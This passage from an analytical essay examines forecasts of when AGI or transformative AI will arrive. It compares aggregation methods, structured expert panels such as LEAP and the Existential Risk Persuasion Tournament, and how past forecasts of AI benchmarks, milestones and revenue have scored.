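Switching from the mean to the median mainly changed the two ends of the curve. By 2048, the original curves give slightly more than 50% for tasks and slightly less than 20% for occupations, so a plain average of the two would be about 35%, while Adamczewski's median gives 20%. The plain average would be 65% by 2110, but his median reaches 80% by 2103. On the same answers, the median makes the group look more certain that full automation will arrive in the second half of this century, and much less inclined to expect it in the next two decades.

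Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement, and says he chose it for convenience. The median also suits the answers about occupations badly. For 2080 and 2100, these cluster near 0% and 100%, so the median could change sharply if a few respondents moved from one cluster to the other. A government worried about early arrival has good reason to prefer the mean, which better reflects the minority who expect it soon.

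He is more confident about showing how much respondents disagree. He suggests reporting that the median expert gives a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. He also includes the range for the middle half of respondents, which is 1% to 60% for 2048 and 25% to 100% for 2103. He advises against publishing only the year by which the chance reaches 50%.

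It is harder to decide whether to merge the task and occupation questions. Adamczewski argues that readers will remember a single date anyway, and that separate results let them choose the one they like. Of seven articles he found that cited either date from the 2023 survey, six gave only the task date. He also points out that AI Impacts already merges the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which are far apart too. But those two formats ask about the same event, while the task and occupation questions may not. The date of 2073 also depends on giving the two questions equal weight. AI Impacts planned to use his code for later surveys, but Portfolio still gives separate dates for tasks and occupations when reporting the 2024 results.

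## Structured panels that have forecast AI arrival dates

An organiser could use performance weights in most of these combination rules. No published study of AI arrival dates seems to have trained its experts, scored them on seed questions and then weighted their forecasts by performance, though several have used parts of this procedure.

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts use the IDEA protocol, a structured elicitation method, to estimate the parameters of risk models at several levels of AI capability. But they take each level as given, so they don't forecast when AI will reach it.

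Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee ran a survey at three AI conferences in 2018 and reported it in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). Some years later, they tested their calibration app on football forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the most recent forecasts from a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes that panel's design. The institute also ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022.

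| Study | Event | Calibration training | Questions that can be scored | Weights | Year the forecast reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference survey, 2018 | AI can do 50% of paid human tasks, or one system can do 99% | None | Four, not scored in the paper | Equal | 2030 for the first event, 2075 for the second |
| Tournament, 2022 | One system meets a list of criteria for "advanced AI" | None known | Yes | None based on accuracy | 2060 (superforecasters), 2046 (experts) |
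| Expert panel, 2026 | Most panel members agree that AGI exists | Feedback planned | Yes | Demographic | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), assuming it happens before 2100 |

### The 2018 conference survey

Gruetzemacher and colleagues approached randomly chosen attendees at two large conferences in Stockholm, ICML and IJCAI, and at a smaller one in Prague on human-level AI. They collected 406 email addresses and got 164 complete responses, a completion rate of 40%, compared with 10% to 17% for AI Impacts, which invites researchers by email. They excluded seven people in jobs such as sales and journalism from the statistical analysis, which left 157 experts.

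They define transformative AI as AI that replaces people in at least half of economically useful work. The questionnaire instead used the term "human tasks", meaning all the different tasks people are currently paid to do. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do 50%, 90% and 99% of these tasks at least as well as a typical human. They counted the combined abilities of all AI systems for "narrow" AI, whereas a single system had to reach the given percentage by itself for "broadly capable" AI.

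Gruetzemacher and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers and took the median of the curves. The table gives the wait in years from 2018.

| What AI can do | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, all systems together | 3 | 12 | 28 |
| 90% of tasks, all systems together | 10 | 25 | 49 |
| 90% of tasks, one system | 16 | 33 | 60 |
| 99% of tasks, all systems together | 22 | 50 | 97 |
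| 99% of tasks, one system | 28 | 56 | 99 |

The share of tasks affects the date much more than the number of systems. Raising the share from 90% to 99% adds 25 years if many systems can share the work, while requiring a single system adds six to eight years. The first row is closest to the researchers' definition of transformative AI and gives a date of about 2030, but it concerns what AI could do, while the definition requires AI to have actually replaced people.

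The respondents' answers were fairly consistent. In a separate question, the median respondent thought AI could already do 21.5% of human tasks, and would be able to do 40% in five years and 60% in ten. Linear interpolation between the last two figures gives seven and a half years until AI can do half of all tasks, compared with 12 years in the table. That gap of four or five years is much smaller than the 69-year gap between tasks and occupations in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The answers may have been more consistent because the same people answered every question, in ascending order from 50% to 99%. However, the survey used only the fixed-probabilities format, which has produced earlier dates in the AI Impacts surveys.

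The questionnaire also included four "calibration questions", which served as seed questions. Each asked for the probability of an AI milestone that could plausibly happen within three years. Two were about self-driving cars, one about level four (no driver needed, but only under limited conditions) by the end of 2019 and the other about level five (no such limits) by the end of 2021. A third was about milestones at the AI company DeepMind. The fourth was about whether OpenAI's system would beat a professional team at the video game Dota 2 in the Stockholm version, and whether deepfakes would be used to affect the coming American elections in the Prague version.

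Some of these outcomes were still unknown when Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote the paper, so they tried a substitute, "naïve calibration". They flagged the 41 of 157 experts who had answered 0% or 100% to any of the four questions, reasoning that nobody without inside information should be certain about the future.

They then checked whether the flag helped explain the experts' forecasts, after allowing for job, region, conference and gender. It had no detectable relation to the median date in any of the five scenarios. In the two 99% scenarios, it was associated with a wider range between the 10% and 90% dates (p = 0.03 in the many-system scenario and 0.01 in the single-system scenario). If the analysis used natural logarithms, the range in the single-system scenario was about 1.8 times as wide with the flag as without it.

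It would be odd if people who were too certain about the next three years were less certain than others about the next century. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not state which group they coded as 1. If they gave the 1 to people who had avoided 0% and 100%, the finding is only that cautious people give wider ranges. Only these two of their ten comparisons had p-values below 0.05. Adding the flag worsened the reported fit for four of the five median dates, which should not happen in this kind of regression if both versions use the same respondents. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the results inconclusive and recommend a more carefully designed experiment.

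The flag is also a poor substitute for a score, because a forecaster can be certain and right. An expert who had given a 0% chance of a level-five car being available by the end of 2021 would have been flagged despite a perfect Brier score on the question, because no such car was available.

The 2019 paper does not score the four questions, but their three-year horizon has passed, so anyone who has the experts' answers could score them now. The scores would be weak evidence. Four questions are only half the minimum Cooke originally recommended, and the Stockholm and Prague groups had only three in common. Anyone too optimistic about self-driving cars would probably do badly on both questions about them. The scorer might also have to decide whether a small taxi service in one city made level-four cars "available".

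Better seed questions would have been useful because the groups disagreed widely. For a single system that can do 99% of tasks, people at the Prague conference predicted waits less than half as long as the others did, again assuming natural logarithms, and gave ranges less than half as wide. Nobody measured their calibration, which would determine whether their forecasts deserved more weight.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

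The tournament covered AI, nuclear weapons, climate change and biotechnology. Superforecasters and subject experts worked in teams, and each team summarised its members' main arguments. For outcomes too distant to check, the organisers rewarded people for predicting other forecasters' answers, a method called reciprocal scoring.

According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the superforecasters gave a 50% chance that advanced AI would exist by 2060, while the experts gave the same chance by 2046. Both groups were small. The superforecasters gave only a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. A model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimates how much computing power transformative AI would require. With some of the superforecasters' other forecasts as inputs, it yielded a 3% chance that this much computing power would be attainable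 by 2030.

It isn't clear whether 2060 or 2046 deserved more trust. The superforecasters had proven records, mostly on geopolitical questions, while the experts knew more about AI. Sarma and colleagues say there is no empirical basis for weighting one kind of expertise against the other in forecasts of AGI. The teams' discussions didn't settle the question either. Murphy and colleagues report that debate in the tournament generally failed to resolve disagreements.

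These dates are now mainly of historical interest. The tournament took place before ChatGPT launched, and superforecasters on the institute's current panel give much earlier dates, though for a different event.

### How the expert panel works

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed experts roughly once a month since June 2025. The institute tries to recruit the people policymakers would be most likely to consult. It invited highly cited computer scientists and economists, technical staff at AI companies, and researchers at policy organisations. Of the about 4,000 people on its lists, 280 completed at least one of the first three surveys. Referrals and other sources raised the total to 339. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public.

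Experts earn $2,000 for a full year and can win prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, about three times as long as the AI Impacts questionnaire takes.

The panel weights its experts, but not by performance. The weights make the respondents resemble the people the institute originally planned to invite. They adjust for age, experience, gender, education, continent, employment at a leading AI laboratory and ties to effective altruism (a movement that has paid particular attention to risks from AI). They also give computer science, economics, industry and policy each a quarter of the total weight.

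Some of these adjustments are large. In the first survey, 8% of respondents worked at a leading laboratory, compared with 18% of the target group, and weighting raised their share to 16%. It also cut the share with ties to effective altruism from 28% to 12%. Murphy and colleagues found that the main results hardly changed. This is some evidence that the panel's forecasts don't depend on who replied, but it doesn't show that they are accurate.

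On most numerical questions, panel members give values at 25%, 50% and 75% probability. The institute's headline result is usually the median of the experts' 50% values. To show the full spread of opinion, the institute fits a curve to each expert's answers and combines the curves in a linear pool, using the demographic weights. Murphy and colleagues warn that the pooled curve may be less reliable at its two ends, because panel members give no values for probabilities below 25% or above 75%.

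The panel scores probabilities with the Brier score and quantiles with a rule that takes account of distance. If a forecaster gives the value q for probability τ and the outcome is y, her penalty is:

τ(y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below it

Suppose she gives a 25% chance that generative AI will assist with less than 9% of working hours. If the true figure is 18%, her penalty is 0.25 × 9 = 2.25. If it is 5%, her penalty is 0.75 × 4 = 3, although she missed by less than half as much. The second penalty is larger because she had called an outcome below 9% unlikely. As with the Brier score, she gets the best expected score by stating what she believes.

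The questions use different units, so the institute plans to rescale each question's scores before combining them. Murphy and colleagues leave the exact method to a later publication.

The panel already asks questions that could serve as seed questions. In spring 2026, for instance, members forecast how long a software task, measured in human expert time, AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. As such questions resolve, Murphy and colleagues plan to identify the most accurate forecasters. They also plan to show members their own results and test whether this improves later forecasts, which would be a slow form of calibration training. The panel would then lack only the weighting of forecasts by accuracy, which Murphy and colleagues do not announce.

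In one early analysis, they compared the forecasts of more and less accurate members of the public, whose accuracy they had scored in other studies. More accurate people tended to expect slower progress in some applications, including drug discovery and self-driving taxis, but more growth in AI investment and AI companionship. The relationships were weak, with rank correlations between −0.2 and 0.27, so weighting the public's answers by accuracy would probably change them little. The comparison included no experts and no question about when AGI would arrive.

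### The panel's date for AGI

In April and May 2026 the institute asked the panel about AGI. It defined this as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. Running the system may cost up to five times as much as the human labour. (A footnote in the institute's article sets a different standard, "top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks".)

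Panel members forecast AGI indirectly, by giving the probability that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and the year in which this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance. Assuming the panel does agree, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

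The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree before 2100. Multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by 80% gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Linear interpolation between the last two puts the unconditional forecast at 50% in about 2057. This is approximate because the 80% and the years are medians of separate answers.

Machine learning researchers surveyed by AI Impacts at the end of 2024 gave a much earlier date, 2042, although the event they forecast, HLMI, is harder in some respects because it includes physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than workers. The panel's AGI, however, must be on sale and recognised by a majority of experts. The panel's inclusion of economists and policy researchers is unlikely to explain the difference, because Murphy and colleagues found few significant differences between fields in the first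 three surveys. Panel members spend longer on their answers, which might have made them more cautious, but nobody has tested this.

Letting the panel decide when AGI has arrived gives the question a clear answer, but it means the forecasters are partly predicting opinion. Experts who disagree about current systems may still disagree when one meets the definition, so a majority could take years to recognize that AGI has arrived. A majority could also declare it too early if a system impresses people before it can do everything the definition requires. The question runs until 2100, so the people who answer it at the end will not be the ones who made the forecasts.

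In a question closer to transformative AI, the institute asked how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 9, "technology of the millennium", includes agriculture and the Industrial Revolution. On average, experts gave a 24% chance of level 9 and an 11% chance of level 10, the highest. Together, these give a 35% chance of something like transformative AI by 2040, up from 32% in summer 2025.

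The experts gave a higher chance of an impact on that scale by 2040 than of a majority for AGI by 2039. The first figure is a mean and the second comes from medians, so they are not strictly comparable. Both could still be right, since AI could transform society without outperforming professionals in every occupation.

Because the panel keeps the same members, researchers can also separate changes of mind from changes in who responds, which has been difficult for AI Impacts. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who took both surveys, the expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. These changes are small on a scale where each level represents a roughly tenfold difference in impact, and about three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast.

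### The dispute over three scenarios

In its first survey, the panel considered three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. AI would be a capable assistant in the slow scenario, an effective collaborator in the moderate one, and at least a match for the best humans in most fields in the rapid one. Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert gave the slow scenario a 28% chance and the rapid one 23%.

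*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), an online forum post, objects that even the survey's slow scenario involves a lot of progress. In that scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load dishwashers in some homes. Respondents could not choose near-stagnation, so the scenarios may have raised their expectations.

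One of the report's authors replied, in a personal capacity, that respondents were choosing the "best matching" scenario, so the slow one also covered anything slower. Some respondents even thought it had already happened. The critic answered that the wording could still influence even sophisticated respondents. This seems right, but measuring the influence would require a second version of the question. The author said the institute was testing the effects of wording elsewhere in the panel.

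A second, more serious objection is that the survey asked what percentage of panel members would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was. Suppose one expert is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" because some members are always more impressed by AI than others. Another thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both could answer 23%, but only the second expert's answer is a probability that AI progress will be rapid.

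Even the second expert might answer differently. She will say 0% if she reports the most likely vote, and 23% if she reports the average over both possibilities. The panel scores its other point estimates by squared error, which rewards reporting the average. If it scores this question the same way, an expert who understood the rule and expected a unanimous vote would have given her true probability. But respondents may not have worked this out. The pseudonymous writer titotal argues in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that many probably misread the long, complicated question.

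The institute has changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, but it maintains that the problem does not affect its major findings. titotal recommends asking for the probability directly and adding more questions that can be scored. The 2026 AGI question avoids the confusion because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree. It still depends on the panel's future opinion.

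### Choosing and weighting forecasters by their record

The forecasting group Samotsvety selects members by their forecasting record and has published joint forecasts of AGI. Selecting members this way is a crude form of performance weighting, in which forecasters outside the group get no weight. It needs no seed questions about AI, but it assumes that people who forecast well on other subjects will also forecast AGI well.

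A reader commenting on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* suggests also forecasting economic growth, or AI's share of the inputs to the economy. These forecasts could be checked every year, so Samotsvety would have a track record on AI's effects long before anyone could score an AGI date. The reader concedes that the economy will probably lag behind what the most advanced systems can do. A good score on growth might therefore be weak evidence that the group can predict when those systems will arrive.

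Alongside its community prediction, the public forecasting website Metaculus used to publish a second forecast that gave more weight to people with better records. Metaculus could base these weights on far more questions than Cooke's panels answer, so luck affected them less. But the questions came from many fields besides AI, and users choose which ones to answer, so their records are harder to compare.

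When the research group Epoch AI reviewed published forecasts of transformative AI, its staff instead weighted each forecast by how convincing they found its method. This approach can account for flaws that no score would reveal, such as a badly worded question or an implausible model. But the weights are also expert opinions, and nobody has scored the people who chose them.

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, compares five groups of forecasters. All five have moved their dates earlier in recent years, and arrival before 2030 is within the range of their views. The review finds none of the forecasts especially reliable, and concludes that they neither show that AGI will arrive soon nor rule it out.

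## How past forecasts of AI progress have scored

Nobody can score forecasts of when AGI will arrive yet, but the dates for many forecasts of smaller steps in AI have passed. These forecasts came from most of the groups whose AGI dates people quote, including machine learning researchers and superforecasters.

Old forecasts of human-level AI itself are much harder to score. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 of them in 2012. Every forecast whose date has passed was wrong, and the rest are still open, so the collection would make past forecasters look too optimistic even if their dates turned out to be spread evenly around the truth. Forecasters who named a year without a probability also can't be given a Brier score. People who publish predictions may hold stronger views than colleagues who don't.

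### Researchers and the 32 milestones

In its 2016 survey, AI Impacts also asked researchers when AI would reach 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry, writing a good high-school essay or beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds. Patrick Levermore, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, scored the median answers in his 2023 report, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*. Because the survey had asked when a well-resourced laboratory could manage each task within a year, he allowed an extra year, comparing the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey with what AI had publicly done by February 2023.

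The experts were about right on the overall pace of progress. By his rough estimate, their forecasts implied that about nine of the 32 milestones would have happened. He judged that ten had, but he was unsure about some of them and gave a 90% range of 7 to 15. The experts' Brier score was 0.21, where lower is better and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. They would have scored 0.27 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected each to take two-thirds as long.

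The experts were worse at predicting which milestones would come first. Someone who gave every milestone the same 28% chance (nine in 32) would have scored 0.22, about the same as the experts. When Levermore shuffled the dates among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31, which he takes as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas would move fastest. But he shuffled them only once, and the average over many shuffles would be about 0.27.

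Respondents seem not to have distinguished much between tasks. For 13 of the 32 milestones, the median respondent gave a 10% chance within five years and a 50% chance within ten. The 13 included transcribing speech, writing a top-forty song, assembling any Lego set and beating a human in a five-kilometre race. By Levermore's count, AI had reached four of them.

In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the writer Scott Alexander was impressed by the 2016 forecasts until he looked at the 2022 survey, which asked about the same milestones. Nine of them had happened by the time he wrote, all before the median date that respondents gave in 2022, and eight before the date by which respondents gave them even a 10% chance. Some had happened before the survey. The poker program Pluribus had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, yet respondents expected AI to be good enough to win that tournament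 in 2027.

All nine milestones reached by 2023 were bound to be early, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024. The eight that arrived before their 10% date are stronger evidence of miscalibration. If the forecasts were calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones would ever arrive that early.

Alexander points to five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey ended. Respondents had expected these to take between four and ten years, about as long as they gave other hard tasks. He uses these cases to answer the objection that respondents may have taken a question about something AI could already do to mean something harder. He also found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which respondents expected AI to reach the milestones and the actual order.

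Alexander suspects that people choose a wait that sounds reasonable, whatever year they are asked. He compares this with "Platt's law", an old joke that transformative AI is always about 30 years away. Between 2016 and 2022, the median milestone date moved three years later. It would have stayed the same if respondents had kept to fixed dates, and moved six years later if they had kept to fixed waits. On this account, the 2016 respondents did well partly because a wait of five to ten years happened to be about right for many of the tasks. The 2022 respondents gave similar waits when some of the same tasks were only months away.

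The largest reported forecasting error by researchers is in mathematics. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that respondents to AI Impacts' December 2024 survey gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. If the proof holds, the solution came 21 months after the survey and about 28 years before the median date. Todd had given such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

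### Superforecasters against subject experts

The groups in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament answered the same questions, so their forecasts can be compared. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scores forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI outcomes.

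| What happened | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

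The experts gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. Both groups expected slower progress, but the superforecasters were further off. The difference looks smaller in Brier scores. On the original scale, a forecast of 2.3% for the Olympiad result scores 1.91, a forecast of 8.6% scores 1.67, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.50.

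The two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and biological and nuclear weapons. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Their median forecast for the cost of green hydrogen in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram, against $4.50 for the superforecasters, and the actual cost was $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual total was 0.01 million. The experts' smaller errors on AI may therefore reflect specialists' usual optimism about their own field as much as any insight into it.

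Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. On the AI benchmarks, a forecast of no change would presumably have missed by even more than the superforecasters did. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, enough to give weak evidence of an advantage over the no-change algorithm but not over the trend algorithm.

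### Early results from the expert panel

Few questions on the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel have resolved so far. One early result comes from LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of programming ability. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best system to solve 14% of the test's hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33% by the time the institute published these forecasts, according to its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

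A reader commented that the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, and three between them. Because each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, a modest improvement can look like five years of progress. Todd gives a higher figure for the end of 2025, 53%, which would be eight problems. By either figure, AI reached the median expert's forecast for 2030 about five years early.

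The panel's spring 2026 question about the longest software task AI will complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year is still open. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best result measured by the research organisation METR was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a result of 3.1 hours.

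This result had passed the public's median but was about 18 minutes below the experts' and 24 minutes below the superforecasters'. The best result can only rise, so forecasts below 3.1 hours were already too low. The rest can't be scored until the end of the year. The survey stayed open until 11 May, so some members may also have known about Mythos when they answered. Todd, a panel member, had forecast six hours and considers this on track.

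Superforecasters no longer consistently predict slower AI progress than experts. The median superforecaster predicted that AI would reach eight hours on the same measure in 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2037 for the median member of the public.

### A survey of 421 AI enthusiasts

The website AI Digest ran a survey asking people to forecast AI's progress in 2025. It was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About three-quarters said they had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so the group was far more confident that HLMI would arrive early than the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts were. The results below come from Epoch AI's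 *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Question | Level at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing software problems | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
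| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Epoch AI considers the benchmark forecasts mostly accurate. The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. During the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was well below the eventual result before the announcement and somewhat above it afterwards, so pooling the two groups gave a figure close to the result.

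The respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 65% for models acting autonomously. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The medians have an average Brier score of 0.52 on the original scale, slightly worse than the 0.50 from forecasting 50% each time. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no result because OpenAI removed the category.

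About a third of the respondents also gave usable 80% ranges. Between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained the outcome on each of the five benchmarks, compared with 73% for public concern and 58% for revenue. Overall, about 77% of the 906 ranges contained the outcome, which is close to the intended 80% and much better than most untrained people manage. But all the ranges for one question depend on the same outcome, so this amounts to seven tests of calibration, some of them closely related.

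Respondents underestimated revenue the most. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but Epoch AI argues that this explains only part of the error. The companies' true revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion a year, and many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the true figure would have given $19.2 billion, still far below the actual $30.4 billion. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

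### Was everyone too slow?

Todd argues that almost everyone underestimated AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. By his account, superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only the leaders of AI companies, he says, were mostly too optimistic, by a small margin.

His evidence comes from questions the Forecasting Research Institute wrote for the expert panel, the AI Impacts question about mathematics, and his own published expectations. He chose which of these to discuss. He forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel did, but the best system reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist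 with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%. For three of his own five formal forecasts, the outcome fell within his range. The other two forecasts were much too slow.

Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever company leaders predicted would happen in six months happened in six to 18 months. At the upper end, that is three times as long as predicted, which seems a small error only because the period is short. If "AGI in five years" were wrong by the same factor, AGI would take 15 years.

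In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) examined 69 questions about AI that had resolved by June 2023, out of 111 commissioned by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He found no evidence of bias overall, but forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, though this could have been chance. Forecasts that were too optimistic often missed by a large margin.

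Prieto doubts that all these measures are informative about AI. One question was about the computing power of the world's leading supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Most of the forecasts also resolved before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they cannot refute Todd's claim about 2025 and 2026. But they do show that forecasters have not always underestimated AI.

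AI questions may also be harder than average. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. Metaculus forecasts beat a simple statistical rule on both sets, but by about 30% less on the AI questions. He notes that Metaculus may ask harder questions about AI, or its users may know less about AI than about other subjects.

The popular explanation that benchmark scores run ahead of practical effects fits only some of these errors. It fits Prieto's results and the overestimate of public concern in 2025, but not revenue, which grew faster than even very optimistic people expected. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely quickly, put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic's was about $65 billion, although Todd reports that events overall had moved at only 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

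But AI revenue may grow long before AI changes the wider economy. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on total output or employment by now, and he thinks they were right. This matters because transformative AI is defined by its effect on society. Forecasters who underestimated how fast benchmark scores and company revenue would rise may still have been right about how slowly the wider economy responds.

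The choice of questions affects the result too. The best score on a fixed benchmark cannot fall, so if it starts at 2%, a forecaster has little room to be surprised by a low score. Companies also work to improve their scores on popular benchmarks, which organisers tend to ask about. The laundry and Angry Birds milestones had no such attention, and AI reached neither by the median date given in 2016.

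Many of the recent misses probably come from a speedup in AI capabilities progress, which Epoch AI has found began in 2024. Todd says that in early 2025 he often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one because he didn't know whether the faster pace would last. It did, so forecasts made this way would all be too low, and they could all become too high if progress slowed.

### Near-term accuracy and long-run views

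Two studies have tested whether people who forecast the near term well hold different views about the long term. In one of them, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the accuracy of participants in the 2022 tournament on resolved questions with their estimates of several catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. But the accuracy scores covered climate and weapons as well as AI, and the long-run forecasts concerned disasters rather than arrival dates, so the test could have missed a link between accuracy on AI questions and predicted dates for AGI.

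The experts, who forecast advanced AI for 2046, gave higher probabilities to the AI progress that actually occurred than the superforecasters did, who forecast it for 2060. This hints at a link between expecting advanced AI sooner and giving higher probabilities to that progress, but with only two groups, any other difference between them could explain the result.

Epoch AI compared respondents to the AI Digest survey who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. On the benchmark questions, the first group averaged −0.014 and the second 0.059, where higher is better. This difference is tiny compared with the range of individual scores on the survey's leaderboard, about −6 to 2, and it was not statistically significant (p = 0.39).

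Accuracy and dates may still be related. Nine in ten respondents expected HLMI by 2040, so the test mostly compares people with similar, early dates and includes few who would say 2060 or 2080. One year of benchmark results may also be too little to separate the groups.

The people with earlier dates tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, for example on FrontierMath, but Epoch AI points out that the two need not go together. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away, while Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, had a median forecast of around 2031. According to Epoch AI, they differ crucially in how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress towards HLMI. They could make identical benchmark forecasts for the coming year and still disagree by decades about HLMI, so scoring those forecasts would not help to show whose HLMI date was more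 accurate.

*Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by the AI Futures Project (which produced *AI 2027*), says the same survey would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for 2030, because the median respondent expected it then and was about right on benchmarks. But respondents with later dates forecast the benchmarks equally well, so the same reasoning would put HLMI on track for their dates too.

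Other questions in the tournament resolve in 2030, and some are much more directly about the arrival of AGI. For example, the experts gave a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, while the superforecasters gave 1%.

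## Whether accuracy on near-term questions justifies weights on distant dates

Performance weighting assumes that experts who did better on the seed questions will also forecast the arrival date better. Colson and Cooke tested the classical model's weights on questions that were not used to set them, but those questions came from the same study. An AI panel would have to extend the assumption much further, because its seed questions would resolve within a year or two and the arrival date could be decades away.

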